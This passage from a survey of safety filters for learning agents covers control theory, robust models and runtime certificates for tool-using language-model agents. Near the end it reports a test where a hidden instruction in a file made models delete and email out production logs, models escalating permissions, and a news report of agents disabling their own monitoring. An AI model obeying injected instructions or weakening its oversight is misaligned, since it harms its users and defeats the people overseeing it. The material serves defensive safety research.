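With the exact filter, the agent came within 0.03 of the best safe return, as the theorem predicts. The cautious filter made the return 10 per cent worse. It was designed for a simplified cart that can change speed instantly, and it limits the speed to half the remaining distance to the edge. At a distance of 0.5 from the edge, the real cart could still stop from a speed of 1, but the filter allows only 0.25. The lax filter was designed for the same simplified cart but has a higher speed limit. It produced the best return in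 the table because it let the cart leave the safe zone in every trial.

For most machines, designers cannot compute the largest safe set, so they cannot know how much a cautious filter lowers the best achievable performance. Zhang and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the performance of their learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one. Their result on the cart suggests that a good approximation may reduce performance very little, but for a complex robot there is no exact answer to compare it with.

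### When no policy is perfectly safe

A largest safe set may not exist. In the noisy pendulum experiments of 2002, the random disturbances had no upper limit, so any state could in principle follow any other. If leaving the upright zone counted as failure, no set of states would be safe and the theorem would not apply.

A designer can then allow a small probability of failure, p. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield for this case that uses an upper bound on the risk in each state. The policies it allows keep the probability of failure within p, and the closer the bound is to the true risk, the closer their best return is to the optimum under that limit. Overestimating the risk therefore lowers the best achievable return here too.

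The system may also start in a state from which failure is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pushing their simulated humanoid, sometimes so hard that none of their controllers kept it out of the protected area. When no safe action exists, their filter searches for the least harmful one. The robot learned to fall away from the protected area instead of trying to keep its balance. It stayed safe in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 22 per cent without a filter, but its average return fell from 123 to 80. A barrier filter that adjusted only the robot's walking velocity kept it safe in 84.5 per cent of trials, with a return of 115.5. When some harm is unavoidable, the designer has to decide how much performance to give up for a small reduction in harm, because the theorem does not determine that trade-off.

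### The speed of learning

An agent can take a very long time to find an excellent policy, even when one is available. The theorem gives no limit on this time, and Oh and colleagues leave the question to future work. The convergence claim is also no stronger than the learning algorithm's existing guarantee. Such guarantees exist for methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, but mostly not for the large neural networks used in robotics. Markgraf and colleagues compared filters inside and outside the policy and found that designs with the same optimum can still differ in how reliably an agent learns.

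In many experiments, a filter speeds up learning because the agent spends less time on failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster training and higher average rewards for an agent that planned the path of a drifting car. At first, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed too far from its path and the trials ended early. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths that needed little correction.

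The filter takes time to compute, so training in fewer steps is not always faster. In the simulated figure-eight, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that an agent trained with the filter needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200, but each step took five times as long, which implies about twice as much computing time overall. With a more detailed, slower simulator, the filter added only 14 per cent to the time for each step. Saving steps is likely to matter more on a real robot, where each trial takes time and may damage the machine. Some of the improvement came from starting each trial in a safe state, which helped even without the filter.

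### Why the restricted agents lost in 2002

Perkins and Barto required their restricted pendulum agent to add energy at every step, which is more than safety requires. A filter that only enforced their energy limit of 2 would have allowed any torque until the pendulum reached that limit. The agents in Experiments 2 and 3 had the same limit but did not have to add energy at every step, and in the final tests they were 1.2 and 1.5 seconds faster than the restricted agent. Most of the restricted agent's disadvantage therefore came from the requirement to add energy. The agent in Experiment 4, which had no energy limit, was only 0.8 seconds faster than the one in Experiment 3, and its different actions may explain part of that difference.

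The theorem's proof also covers forced progress if we replace "safe actions" with "actions that lower L". The proof then shows that the restricted agent can do as well as the best policy that lowers L at every step. For the pendulum, that policy is not the best safe one, because turning round quickly requires pushing against the motion and briefly losing energy. The robot arm had no obstacles to hit, so its higher final costs came only from forced progress.

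The loss depends on how well L measures progress. If L were the lowest possible remaining cost, the rule would exclude no optimal action, provided the drop it required was no larger than that action's cost. But a designer who knew this function would already have solved the problem. Energy is much easier to calculate, but it only roughly reflects the time the pendulum still needs.

A designer could also guarantee success without requiring progress at every step. Suppose the pendulum has to be upright within 40 seconds. The designer can add the elapsed time to the state and count a missed deadline as a failure. A least-restrictive filter would then let the pendulum lose energy at each turn, as long as it could still get upright in time, and the theorem would apply to the deadline as it does to any other safety rule. However, the filter would have to determine from which states the pendulum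 can still meet the deadline. A simple version could simulate the pumping controller, which takes 24.8 seconds from rest, and hand over to it when the remaining time is only just enough.

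## What the guarantee takes for granted

A filter that hands the pendulum to the pumping controller at the last moment works only if the real pendulum swings as the model predicts. The other safety guarantees described so far depend on similar premises. The induction behind their proofs shows that a real machine stays safe if:

1. The model covers everything the machine and its surroundings may do.
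2. The machine starts inside the safe set.
3. The filter receives the machine's true state, or a measurement with a known maximum error.
4. The failure set includes every harm that matters.
5. The filter checks every action in time to change it.

If any of these is false, the machine may still avoid an accident, but the proof no longer shows that it will.

### A car with weaker brakes than its model

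Suppose a designer builds a filter for a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but the real car manages only 4. At 20 metres per second, the filter lets the car come within 40 metres of the wall and then brakes fully. The car hits the wall at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80 ≈ 8.9 metres per second,

or about 32 kilometres per hour. Measuring the car's position and speed along the way does not help. After one second of braking, the car is 22 metres from the wall at 16 metres per second, and even by the filter's own formula it needs 25.6 metres to stop. It has left the safe set, and the filter has no stronger action to choose.

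If the designer had planned for braking of 4, the car would have started to brake fully at 50 metres and stopped in time. The extra 10 metres come from robust design, which requires the restriction to be safe for every model in a bounded family, so the worst model determines the distance. If the family includes a wet road on which the car brakes at 3, the filter must allow 67 metres. If it includes ice, with braking of 1, the filter must allow 200 metres, even on a dry day.

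Perkins and Barto assumed known dynamics in their examples. They pointed out that learning on the real machine is then not strictly necessary, because the agent can train in simulation. For an agent that does not know in advance which system it will face, they suggested a robust control Lyapunov function, which works for a whole class of systems, and conjectured that their approach would extend to such a class.

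The first theorem extends directly to a class of systems if every allowed action lowers the function by at least Δ in every system of the class, because the proof then applies to each system separately. Suppose the braking cart has an unknown mass between 1 and 2 kilograms, and L = ½v². Outside the goal region, a second of braking with at least 1 newton lowers L by at least 0.05, half the previous minimum, so the guaranteed time to the goal doubles from 20 to 40 seconds.

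### Robust control for a learning network

Kretchmar (2000) had already combined learning with robust control in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*. A neural network adds its signal to that of an existing controller, and the program alternates between two phases. In the stability phase, it calculates how far the network's weights can move while the whole system stays provably stable. In the learning phase, it adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning until one of them reaches the edge of its range. It then calculates new ranges around the new weights. Learning stops only if the weights approach values for which the proof fails, because the ranges shrink to zero there.

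Kretchmar tested the method on a simulated mass on a spring that had to follow a moving target. Adding the trained network cut the sum of squared errors from 246.6 to 76.3, although Kretchmar had tuned the original controller badly to leave room for improvement. Reinforcement learning without the stability phases ended with a similarly good controller, but partway through training its network made the system oscillate unstably, which could wreck a real machine.

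The same mathematics can cover uncertainty about the machine. The designer only needs a set of models wide enough to include the correct one. Such a set often includes machines that are harder to control than the real one, so the controller has to be more cautious than the real machine requires. Perkins and Barto thought the method worked well in simulation, but noted that its theory covers only limited forms of dynamics and learning agents.

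### Estimating the family from data

A program can also estimate the range of possible models and narrow it as data come in. Suppose early tests show that the car brakes at 4.5 metres per second squared, give or take 0.5. The filter must plan for 4 and allow 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If further tests narrow the estimate to 4.9, give or take 0.1, it can plan for 4.8 and allow 41.7 metres.

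Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, developed this idea for Lyapunov functions. Their model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction μ of the next state and a measure σ of its uncertainty. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is never further than βσ from μ, for any state, any action and any amount of data. The program then checks a grid of states for the condition

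L(μ) + Kβσ < L(s) − K′τ,

where K limits how steeply L can change, τ is the grid spacing and K′ is a constant that covers the states between grid points. In words, L has to fall even if the prediction is as wrong as the assumption allows.

The program starts with a policy that is known to be safe in a small region. It collects data where the model is most uncertain, but only by taking actions that provably keep the system in the region. As the uncertainty falls, the condition holds in more states and the region grows. The method also requires the dynamics to be continuous, with a known limit on how fast they change. Otherwise, the program could not use data from one state to draw conclusions about neighbouring states.

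Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the estimated safe region had grown but still lay within the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. But for this test they set β to 2 instead of using its very cautious theoretical value. The bound then holds with high probability at each state separately, rather than at all states together. If the intervals at 1,000 grid points each have a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value, 50 of them will miss it on average. The grid also limits the method to systems with few dimensions.

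Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the grid and the Gaussian process with neural networks. They train several networks to predict the next state and use the differences among their predictions to measure uncertainty. They then train a filter, entirely within this model, to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The filter receives 1 point for each step on which the system is safe and uncertainty is low, and loses 1/(1 − γ) points if either condition fails. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, for example, the penalty is 100 points, which equals the discounted total for meeting both conditions forever. A further term rewards the filter for leaving the agent as many actions as possible.

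The filtered agent then collects real data, which improves the model and allows the next filter to be less restrictive. In simulations of a walking robot and a cart balancing a pole, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established safe learning methods, but it does not guarantee that there will be none. Eisele and colleagues state that safety in the model carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate where they are treated as certain. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, the filter will allow the agent to rely on it.

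### Comparing the model with the machine

A model can be imprecise as long as its predictions include what the machine actually does. Engineers call such a model conformant. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a simple model and adding a disturbance large enough to cover what the model leaves out. Engineers can then use conformance checking to verify that the predictions include every recorded behaviour of the machine, and enlarge the disturbance if they do not.

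The check covers only what engineers have recorded. Suppose the weakest braking in 100 tests is 4.2 metres per second squared, and the designer plans for that figure. If the tests are independent and conditions stay the same, the chance that the next stop is weaker than all 100 is 1 in 101, but on the first icy day it may be close to certain.

Some engineers therefore continue the comparison while the machine is running. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) traces work on this problem in several fields, under names such as model-plant mismatch in control theory and the sim-to-real gap in reinforcement learning. In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined it with a restriction on actions. Their controller monitor checks that the agent's action is one that a computer-checked proof allows. Their model monitor checks that the machine then moves as the model's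 equations predict. (*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on this work, does not use both monitors.)

Fulton and Platzer proved that the agent stays safe as long as the model is accurate. If the model monitor detects an error, the agent may take any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the allowed ones. They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can accelerate, brake or hold its speed. In some tests, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with 5 per cent probability, a disturbance the model did not include. The table shows the results from 12,848 starting positions after 100,000 training steps.

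| Agent | Crashed | Lost the leading car | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, no added errors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Restricted, model with errors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, same errors | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restriction still prevented almost all crashes when the model was slightly wrong. However, comparing it with ordinary Q-learning makes it look better than it was, because ordinary Q-learning had learned very little and crashed from 82 per cent of the positions. The restricted agent was also not much use, because it fell too far behind the leading car from 96 per cent of the positions.

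Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes correctly. When they raised the probability of an error to 50 per cent, this version crashed from 34 positions, compared with 41 for the original. Such a small difference may be due to chance.

A monitor can detect a wrong model only after the machine has done something unexpected. The car with weak brakes should slow to 15 metres per second in its first second of full braking, but slows only to 16. If it started braking 40 metres from the wall, it is now 22 metres away and needs 32 to stop, so the warning comes too late. A filter designed for the weaker brakes would have made the car start braking 50 metres from the wall, the minimum distance it needs to stop.

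### Keeping several models until one fails

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) addressed this problem by starting with several models. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all of them, and the program discards any model that conflicts with what it observes. Suppose the models give the car braking of 3, 4 or 5 metres per second squared. The filter first allows for the weakest braking, so at 20 metres per second it requires 67 metres to stop. A brief test of the brakes, well before the wall, shows that the correct value is 4, and the required distance falls to 50 metres. One version of the algorithm makes the agent favour such tests, because ruling out models allows it more actions.

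They proved that the agent stays safe if one of the initial models is correct and there is always an action that is safe under every remaining model. In a cruise-control simulation where the effect of the controls varied between trials, the method never broke a safety constraint. Over 1,000 training trials, it had 204 fewer crashes than their 2018 method and earned more reward.

The proof's main condition is that one of the candidate models is correct, which was true in the simulation. If the car can brake at only 2, observations will eventually rule out all three models. The published algorithm allows any action that is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. A designer using it on a real machine should add a rule for this case, such as stopping as gently as possible, though even that rule has no guarantee without a correct model.

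### Whether rewards lead the agent to the errors

A model that is nearly always right may still be wrong where it matters most. Suppose a filter wrongly allows a dangerous action in 1 per cent of states. An agent that visited all states equally often would meet such an error about once in a hundred steps. But if one of the errors allows a shortcut to the goal, a reward-seeking agent may learn to use it on every trial.

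The cart that Zhang and colleagues rewarded for leaving its safe zone left it in every trial when its filter was too lax. Even when the filter is not too lax, a reward may draw the agent to the edge of the safe set, as it did for the quadrotor that had to fly a loop higher than its ceiling. A small error in the model is most dangerous there, because the agent has no distance to spare.

However, the agent does not seek out errors for their own sake. Oh and colleagues proved that an agent with a valid filter cannot leave the safe set, no matter how hard it pursues rewards. Zhang and colleagues' learned filter, although only approximate, kept the same cart safe in every test trial. An agent that trains in a simulator built from the same equations as its filter cannot learn to exploit the difference between those equations and reality, because it gets no reward for doing so. It may still encounter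 the difference by accident on the real machine.

Training with a filter may teach an agent to stay away from the filter's limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that are trained with the filter's corrections and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. This is encouraging, but a low rate of correction is weak evidence of safety, because the filter would also intervene less if the agent had found dangerous actions that the filter wrongly allows. Tests therefore have to count actual failures, either on the real machine or on a more accurate model than the filter's.

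The states an agent visits also change as it learns, so a filter that worked early in training may fail later. Zhang and colleagues keep old records of failures and near-failures in their filter's training data so that its networks stay accurate on dangerous states the agent no longer visits. Measuring a filter's accuracy on randomly chosen states is not enough, because a trained agent does not visit states at random.

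### Harm that others cause

The model also has to cover other people and machines. If it puts no limits on what they might do, no state is safe for a car, because another driver could hit it even when it is parked. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers therefore often settle for legal or passive safety, which permit collisions that others make unavoidable. A legally safe car avoids collisions as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. A passively safe robot can always stop before a collision, so it is at rest if somebody runs into it.

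Such assumptions can make a large difference to what counts as safe. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the one behind brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, it needs at least 25 metres to stop. The car behind needs 40 metres, so a gap of 15 metres is enough if both start braking at once. But if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car behind runs into it at almost 16 metres per second. The car behind would need a gap of 40 metres to be safe in that case too, and other drivers would keep moving into it.

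The designer can exclude this collision by assuming that cars never stop instantly, or by leaving it out of the failure set because someone else caused it. Both choices restrict the agent's actions in the same way, and neither protects the people in the cars. A proof of legal safety may settle who is to blame for an accident, but it does not show how often accidents will happen. That depends on how often other people break the rules, which engineers have to measure on real roads.

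### The starting state

If a driver hands over control at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, the filter can only make the crash less severe. Fulton and Platzer's 2018 tests left out starting positions from which even full braking would end in a crash, so the zero crashes in their table do not cover such handovers. A designer can require the machine to start at rest or have the filter refuse control in an unsafe state, but refusing leaves the driver to handle the emergency.

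The same problem arises whenever a machine moves from one task to the next. In one of Fulton and Platzer's later simulations, a car has to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Their guarantee covers the whole journey only if the car can safely start the second task from any state in which the first can end. The car may therefore have to leave the intersection more slowly than the intersection alone would require.

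### Sensors and delays

Sensor errors shrink the safe set even when their size has a known limit. If the car's speed may be 1 metre per second higher than measured and the wall 2 metres closer, the filter has to use 21 metres per second in its calculation. The car then needs 44.1 metres to stop, and adding 2 metres for the wall's position makes 46.1. Such a margin doesn't help if a camera misses a pedestrian completely. Krasowski and colleagues therefore say that a provably safe autonomous system also needs a verified perception system. Kushwaha and Biron say that one of the main obstacles to using Lyapunov and barrier methods is that the machine can sometimes observe only part of the state.

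Delays have a similar effect. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels another 4 metres if 0.2 seconds pass between a measurement and the resulting braking. The proof for Fulton and Platzer's cruise control assumes a maximum time between decisions, and it does not apply if the computer takes longer.

Together, the margins for weak brakes, both sensor errors and the delay increase the stopping distance a filter must allow from 40 metres to 61 for a car that appears to be travelling at 20 metres per second. The extra distance is usually unnecessary, because the errors rarely all reach their limits at once. A designer could reduce it by accepting a small probability of failure, but the guarantee would then be only probabilistic.

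Every action the agent can take must also pass through the filter. If the agent can release the handbrake through a separate system, a filter on the accelerator and brake pedal does not cover that action. Agents that act through software often have many separate ways to act that a filter could miss.

### Harms missing from the failure set

A filter prevents only the harms that its designer has listed. Suppose an agent drives a bus with standing passengers, who may fall if it brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared. If the failure set contains only collisions, the filter will brake at 5 metres per second squared whenever it must to avoid a collision, and the passengers may be hurt. The designer can add falls to the failure set, but the bus then needs 100 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 metres per second.

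Adding a second filter for the new harm can leave the agent with no allowed action. At 40 metres from a wall, the collision filter requires braking of 5 and the passenger filter allows at most 2, so no action satisfies both. Each filter has a control-invariant set, but the intersection of the two sets need not be control-invariant. The designer has to compute a new safe set for both harms together, so that the filter intervenes before the two limits conflict. Kushwaha and Biron list running out of allowed actions among the main open problems for barrier methods.

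Every harm on the list also needs a definition in terms of the state, which is easy to give for a collision with a wall but much harder for frightening a pedestrian or blocking an ambulance. No proof can show that the list is complete, because the list is one of the proof's assumptions.

### Proofs for particular systems

Even when all five premises hold, someone has to prove that the safe set is control-invariant. Questions of this kind are undecidable in general, and Perkins and Barto noted that this is true for all five of their properties, from "remain in T" to "converge to T".

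Simple continuous systems can imitate any computer program because a few numbers can store a computer's entire memory. Picture the memory as a tape of digits, with a head that reads and writes one digit at a time. Let x be a decimal whose digits are those to the left of the head, nearest first, and let y hold the digit under the head and those to its right. If the head reads d, writes w and moves one place to the right, the numbers change to

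x′ = (x + w)/10 and y′ = 10y − d.

For example, if x = 0.25 and y = 0.73, the head reads 7. If it writes 4, the new values are x′ = 0.425 and y′ = 0.3. A similar pair of formulas moves the head to the left, and a third number records which instruction comes next. This system needs only three dimensions and simple arithmetic. If T is the set of states in which the program is still running, the system stays in T forever exactly when the program never halts, and no general method can predict whether a program will halt.

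A Lyapunov or barrier function avoids this difficulty by replacing a question about the whole future with a condition on a single step. To prove that the car never hits the wall, the designer only has to show that the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b) at the start and that every allowed action preserves this inequality. Fulton and Platzer's proof for a car facing an obstacle uses essentially this condition. For systems with polynomial formulas, such conditions are statements about the arithmetic of real numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that a computer can determine whether any such statement is true, although it may take far too long.

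Such a function is still hard to find, and sometimes none exists. Suppose that every system that stays in T had a certificate, such as a barrier function, that a computer could check. A program could then simulate any system step by step while trying every possible certificate. Eventually either the simulated system would leave T or the search would find a certificate, so the program could always decide whether a system stays in T. No program can do that, so some safe systems have no certificate that a computer can check. A designer who chooses the actions to fit a known certificate avoids those systems.

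## Applying the method to language-model agents

Many AI agents act on software instead of machines. A language model, a neural network that generates text, receives a request, calls a tool such as "read file" or "send email", receives the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until the task is done. Perkins and Barto's approach of treating the agent as a black box suits such models because nobody can work out a model's decision rule from its billions of parameters, and developers replace models so often that a proof about one is soon out of date.

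### State, dynamics and failure in a file store

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) translates the problem into control theory. The language model is the controller, the software it acts on is the system, and tool calls are the actions. Suppose a company asks an agent to correct a file in the production directory, which the company's live service uses. The agent can read files, change its own permissions, write, delete, send email, or stop and hand over to a person. It needs confirmation before it changes anything in production.

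Baheri and Wei define the state by a few yes-or-no facts that the designer chooses, rather than by the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies, which grows with every step and almost never repeats. In the file store, the facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, may write there, has confirmation and has already deleted something. These four facts give only 16 combinations.

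The dynamics are the probabilities that a call leads from one state to another, since no law of motion connects these states. For example, an agent that reads a file may or may not find the confirmation there. The failure set contains the states that follow an irreversible harm, such as a change to production files without confirmation.

Some rules are harder to express this way. Shawn Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A filter can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. But to stop the assistant from emailing personal information to strangers, the filter has to recognise personal information, and any program that does this will make mistakes. If the program has a 1 per cent chance of missing each forbidden email, independently each time, an agent that proposes 100 of them has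 a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A stricter program misses fewer forbidden emails but blocks more harmless ones. Ray also points out that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on recordings of an unfiltered agent may not hold once the filter is in use.

No filter can enforce certain other rules if it must allow or block irreversible actions in advance and never block a permitted sequence. One example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the agent proposes the payment, the filter cannot determine whether the confirmation will come.

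### Steering to a safe action instead of refusing

Most filters for language models, usually called guardrails, classify a model's output and block it if it looks harmful. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes a filter that uses a learned model to predict the state after each tool call, and removes tools that would lead from that state to an unsafe one.

An agent working in a file store can usually stop without causing further harm. But Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to act is not always safe, because an agent steering a car towards an obstacle will crash if it stops steering. They therefore trained a filter, ReGuard, that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

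ReGuard defines failure by outcomes in the world, not by the wording of the model's output. For an agent with a shop account, the safety margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. As in reachability analysis, the filter estimates the smallest future margin. It does not have access to the true state, so it bases the estimate on a language model's internal representation of the text the agent has seen.

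Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with reinforcement learning in simulation. The model scores possible actions. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter uses the model's own recovery policy, which aims for the highest score.

In the first test setting, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles using only a text description of its surroundings. Pandya and colleagues chose this task because they could compute a nearly ideal filter from the car's exact position and use it for comparison, not because they recommend that language models drive cars. The table shows how each controller did when it drove alone.

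| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Recovery policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Recovery policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Four other language models | 22.3–31.7% | 68.2–76.8% |

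ReGuard came close to the filter that knew the exact position. The comparison with GPT-5 and the other four models is less informative, because those models had no training on this task. ReGuard's monitor also had a serious weakness, because it missed 44 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed to keep the car safe.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to filter three language models of different sizes, without retraining it for each. All three had a higher success rate with ReGuard than with the alternatives. One alternative was a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the fewest failures, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the retrained LlamaGuard often detected danger too late to avoid a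 crash.

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. The test used only eight starting carts, which is too few to show much. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them, as did GPT-4o without special training, while three smaller Llama models each succeeded with four or five.

In the last setting, the filter advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. When the filter gave advice only if it predicted danger, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who heeded only urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. Pandya and colleagues had told the filter which way to steer, so the experiment tested whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

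They name two main limits. Training needs a simulator that reliably signals when harm occurs, which many agent tasks lack, and each filter enforces one fixed specification. They also say that the filter, like other learned safety values, has no formal guarantee.

### A bound on risk from ordinary logs

Baheri and Wei's filter does have a guarantee, and it needs no simulator. Their program works from logs of an agent's past calls and results. For each state and call, it counts how often each outcome followed, then allows for sampling error. Suppose it uses n logged results, a call has k possible outcomes, and there are R combinations of state and call. With probability at least 1 − δ, the differences between the estimated and true probabilities of a call's outcomes add up to at most

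β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

for every combination at once. For example, if reading a file turned up the confirmation in half of 4,000 cases, and R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. The true probability then lies between about 46.8 and 53.2 per cent.

An agent chooses its calls in response to earlier results, so the number of log entries can depend on those results. To keep this from biasing the bound, the designer fixes a number n for each combination before looking at the logs, and the program uses only the first n results. If there are fewer than n, the program allows for any possible outcome, including the worst, being certain to occur. The guarantee therefore holds only if the designer lists every possible outcome of each call.

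The program then computes V_k(s), an upper bound on the probability of harm within the next k calls:

V_k(s) = max over allowed a of max over p of Σ p(s′)V_{k−1}(s′).

Here p ranges over all the outcome probabilities that fit the logs, and the sum is over the next states s′. V is 1 in the failure set and 0 once the agent has stopped. For example, if a call has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing harm and otherwise changes nothing, making it ten times gives a risk of up to 9.6 per cent.

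The formula takes the maximum over allowed calls, so it covers the worst case, an agent that always makes the most dangerous allowed call. The bound therefore holds for every agent whose calls pass through the filter, however it uses the transcript. The company can switch to a new model without repeating the calculation.

To design the filter, the program starts with every call allowed and forbids calls in particular states, one at a time, until the bound for the whole task is at most a chosen limit ε. This procedure can always meet the limit, because an agent that can only stop does no harm. The program keeps the task achievable where possible, but meeting the limit may make the task impossible.

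The method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that any agent behind the filter will cause a listed harm with probability at most ε during one task of limited length. An ε of 5 per cent still permits an average of 50 harmful tasks in 1,000, so a company that runs many tasks needs a much lower limit.

### Tests with five filters and seven agents

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a simulated grid whose exact probabilities they knew. In one example, the program certified a risk of at most 7.2 per cent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. They then built filters from 200 separate sets of logs, and the true risk never exceeded the bound.

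Next, they built a simulated file store like the one described above. They logged 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took a route to harm, and used these logs to build their filter and four alternatives. The last column of the table shows the share of the 96 state-call combinations that each filter forbade.

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with the most harmful agent | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
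| Baheri and Wei's filter | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Forbids calls logged fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |

The last two filters failed because the logs contained no accidents, so treating the logged frequencies as exact gave the dangerous routes a probability of zero. Baheri and Wei's filter treated calls absent from the logs as possibly harmful, and needed to forbid only about four combinations. The scripted agent completed 99 per cent of its tasks with each of the five filters.

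They then placed the filter in front of seven agents: the scripted one and three openly available Qwen2.5 models, each at two randomness settings. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but a fourth refusal in a row ended the run. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the scripted agent and the three models at their least random setting.

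| Agent | Harmful runs, no filter | Harmful runs, with filter | Successful runs, no filter | Successful runs, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The seven agents caused no harm in 1,050 filtered runs. In unfiltered runs, the largest model caused harm only when it met the hidden instruction, which it followed to the end in 31 of 39 cases. When the filter was on, it blocked the deletion each time. The middle model tended to raise its permissions before asking for confirmation. It succeeded more often with the filter, because the filter blocked this step and the model then went back to ask. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the run ended.

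These results support the design, but the sandbox was simple and each model could only reply with the name of one of six tools. Once the filter had blocked every sequence of actions that led to harm, switching models could not make the agent unsafe. A real agent may have a tool that runs any program it writes. The designer would have to forbid this tool or list everything such a program might do.

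The guarantee also requires the chosen facts to capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this on the logs. With all four facts, they found no sign of a missing one. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected the omission in four of seven cases. Such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot prove that it is adequate. If omitted history can shift a call's outcome probabilities by even half a percentage point, the bound for a ten-call task may rise by 5 percentage points, the entire risk limit in the sandbox.

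Finally, the system must respond to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it. A file system does this if the description of the call includes details such as the file's location. People, however, may respond differently to different agents. If a new model is better at persuading an employee to confirm a change, the logged probability of confirmation no longer applies.

### Keeping the filter out of the agent's reach

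An agent that edits software might be able to change its own filter, whereas a car's driving policy cannot rewrite the program that checks its steering. Every proof described so far assumes that the agent cannot weaken the filter. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

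Adding "the filter has changed" to the failure set helps only if the filter can recognise every call that might change it. It is safer to run the filter on a separate system that the agent has no password or permissions for, and to make that system the only route to the tools. The designer then has to show that the separation holds, which is an ordinary computer security problem.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

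*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to get similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world at large, using three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it does not. These parts correspond to the system model, failure set and safety proof in control theory.

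Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent. Max Tegmark, a co-author, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and proposes banning artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as selling drugs without them is banned.

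Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Dickson adds that even with such rules, a proof about the real world would need more accurate data about starting conditions than anyone is likely to have. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology in some proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress.

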